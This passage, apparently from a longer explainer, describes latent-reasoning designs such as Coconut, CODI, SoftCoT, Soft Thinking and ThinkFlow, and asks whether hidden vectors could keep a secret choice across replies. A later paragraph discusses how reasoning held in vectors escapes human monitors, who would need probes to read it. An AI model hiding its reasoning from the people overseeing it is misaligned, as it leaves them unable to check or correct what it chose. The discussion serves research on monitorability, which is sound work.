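- third thought: z₃ = g(h(prompt, z₁, z₂))

After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to writing ordinary text. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes how Coconut learns this. Training starts with fully written reasoning, then replaces the first written step with a vector, then the first two, and so on. It scores the model only on the remaining text, so the vectors have to help it predict that text.

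Later designs produce the vectors in other ways. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, a 2025 design in which a model that reasons in vectors learns to match the hidden states of one that reasons in words. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes two more designs from 2025, SoftCoT and Soft Thinking. In SoftCoT, a small assistant model produces vectors for the main model. Soft Thinking feeds back a mixture of the vectors for possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If "rabbit" had a probability of 60% and "habit" 40%, the next input would be 0.6 times the vector for "rabbit" plus 0.4 times the vector for "habit".

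More vectors don't always improve answers. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), Coconut solved between 31% and 33% of school mathematics problems whether it used 6 vectors or 21.

### Do the vectors outlast a reply?

Coconut and CODI use their vectors to work out one answer. The model can attend to them while it writes that answer, but the text of the conversation doesn't include them. The vectors last into the next reply only if the software saves them or the key-value cache.

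Saving the vectors still wouldn't give each game its own secret number, because the procedure above involves no random draws. The software could recompute the same vectors from the prompt, as it can with the key-value cache.

*ThinkFlow* (2026) describes a system that carries a hidden state across conversations. It stores facts about a user and the user's changing circumstances as vectors instead of text. The researchers report that text-based systems, including A-Mem, took nearly eight times as long to run. But the ThinkFlow system is designed to remember what users reveal, and even if it does that well, it may not store a word the model chose privately. Baldelli and colleagues' test could show whether it does.

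If such a system did keep a secret word, the word would be harder to check than one in a written note. Anyone who opens the note can see "puzzle", notice if it changes and correct it. To check a vector, researchers would have to train a probe, or swap the vector and see how the answers change. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) treats the lack of readable reasoning as a safety concern, because a person monitoring the model can't follow how it reached its answer. The vectors may be partly readable, since researchers could read many simple intermediate results at filler tokens.

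Some designs try to keep part of the reasoning readable. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes one of these, HybridCoT, which alternates between vectors and written text. The paper's own method produces short reasoning made entirely of tokens, so there are no vectors to pass on. Software can store these tokens with the rest of the conversation, and because the software picks them one at a time, they could also record a random choice. But they don't form ordinary sentences, so a person reading them might not know what the model had chosen.
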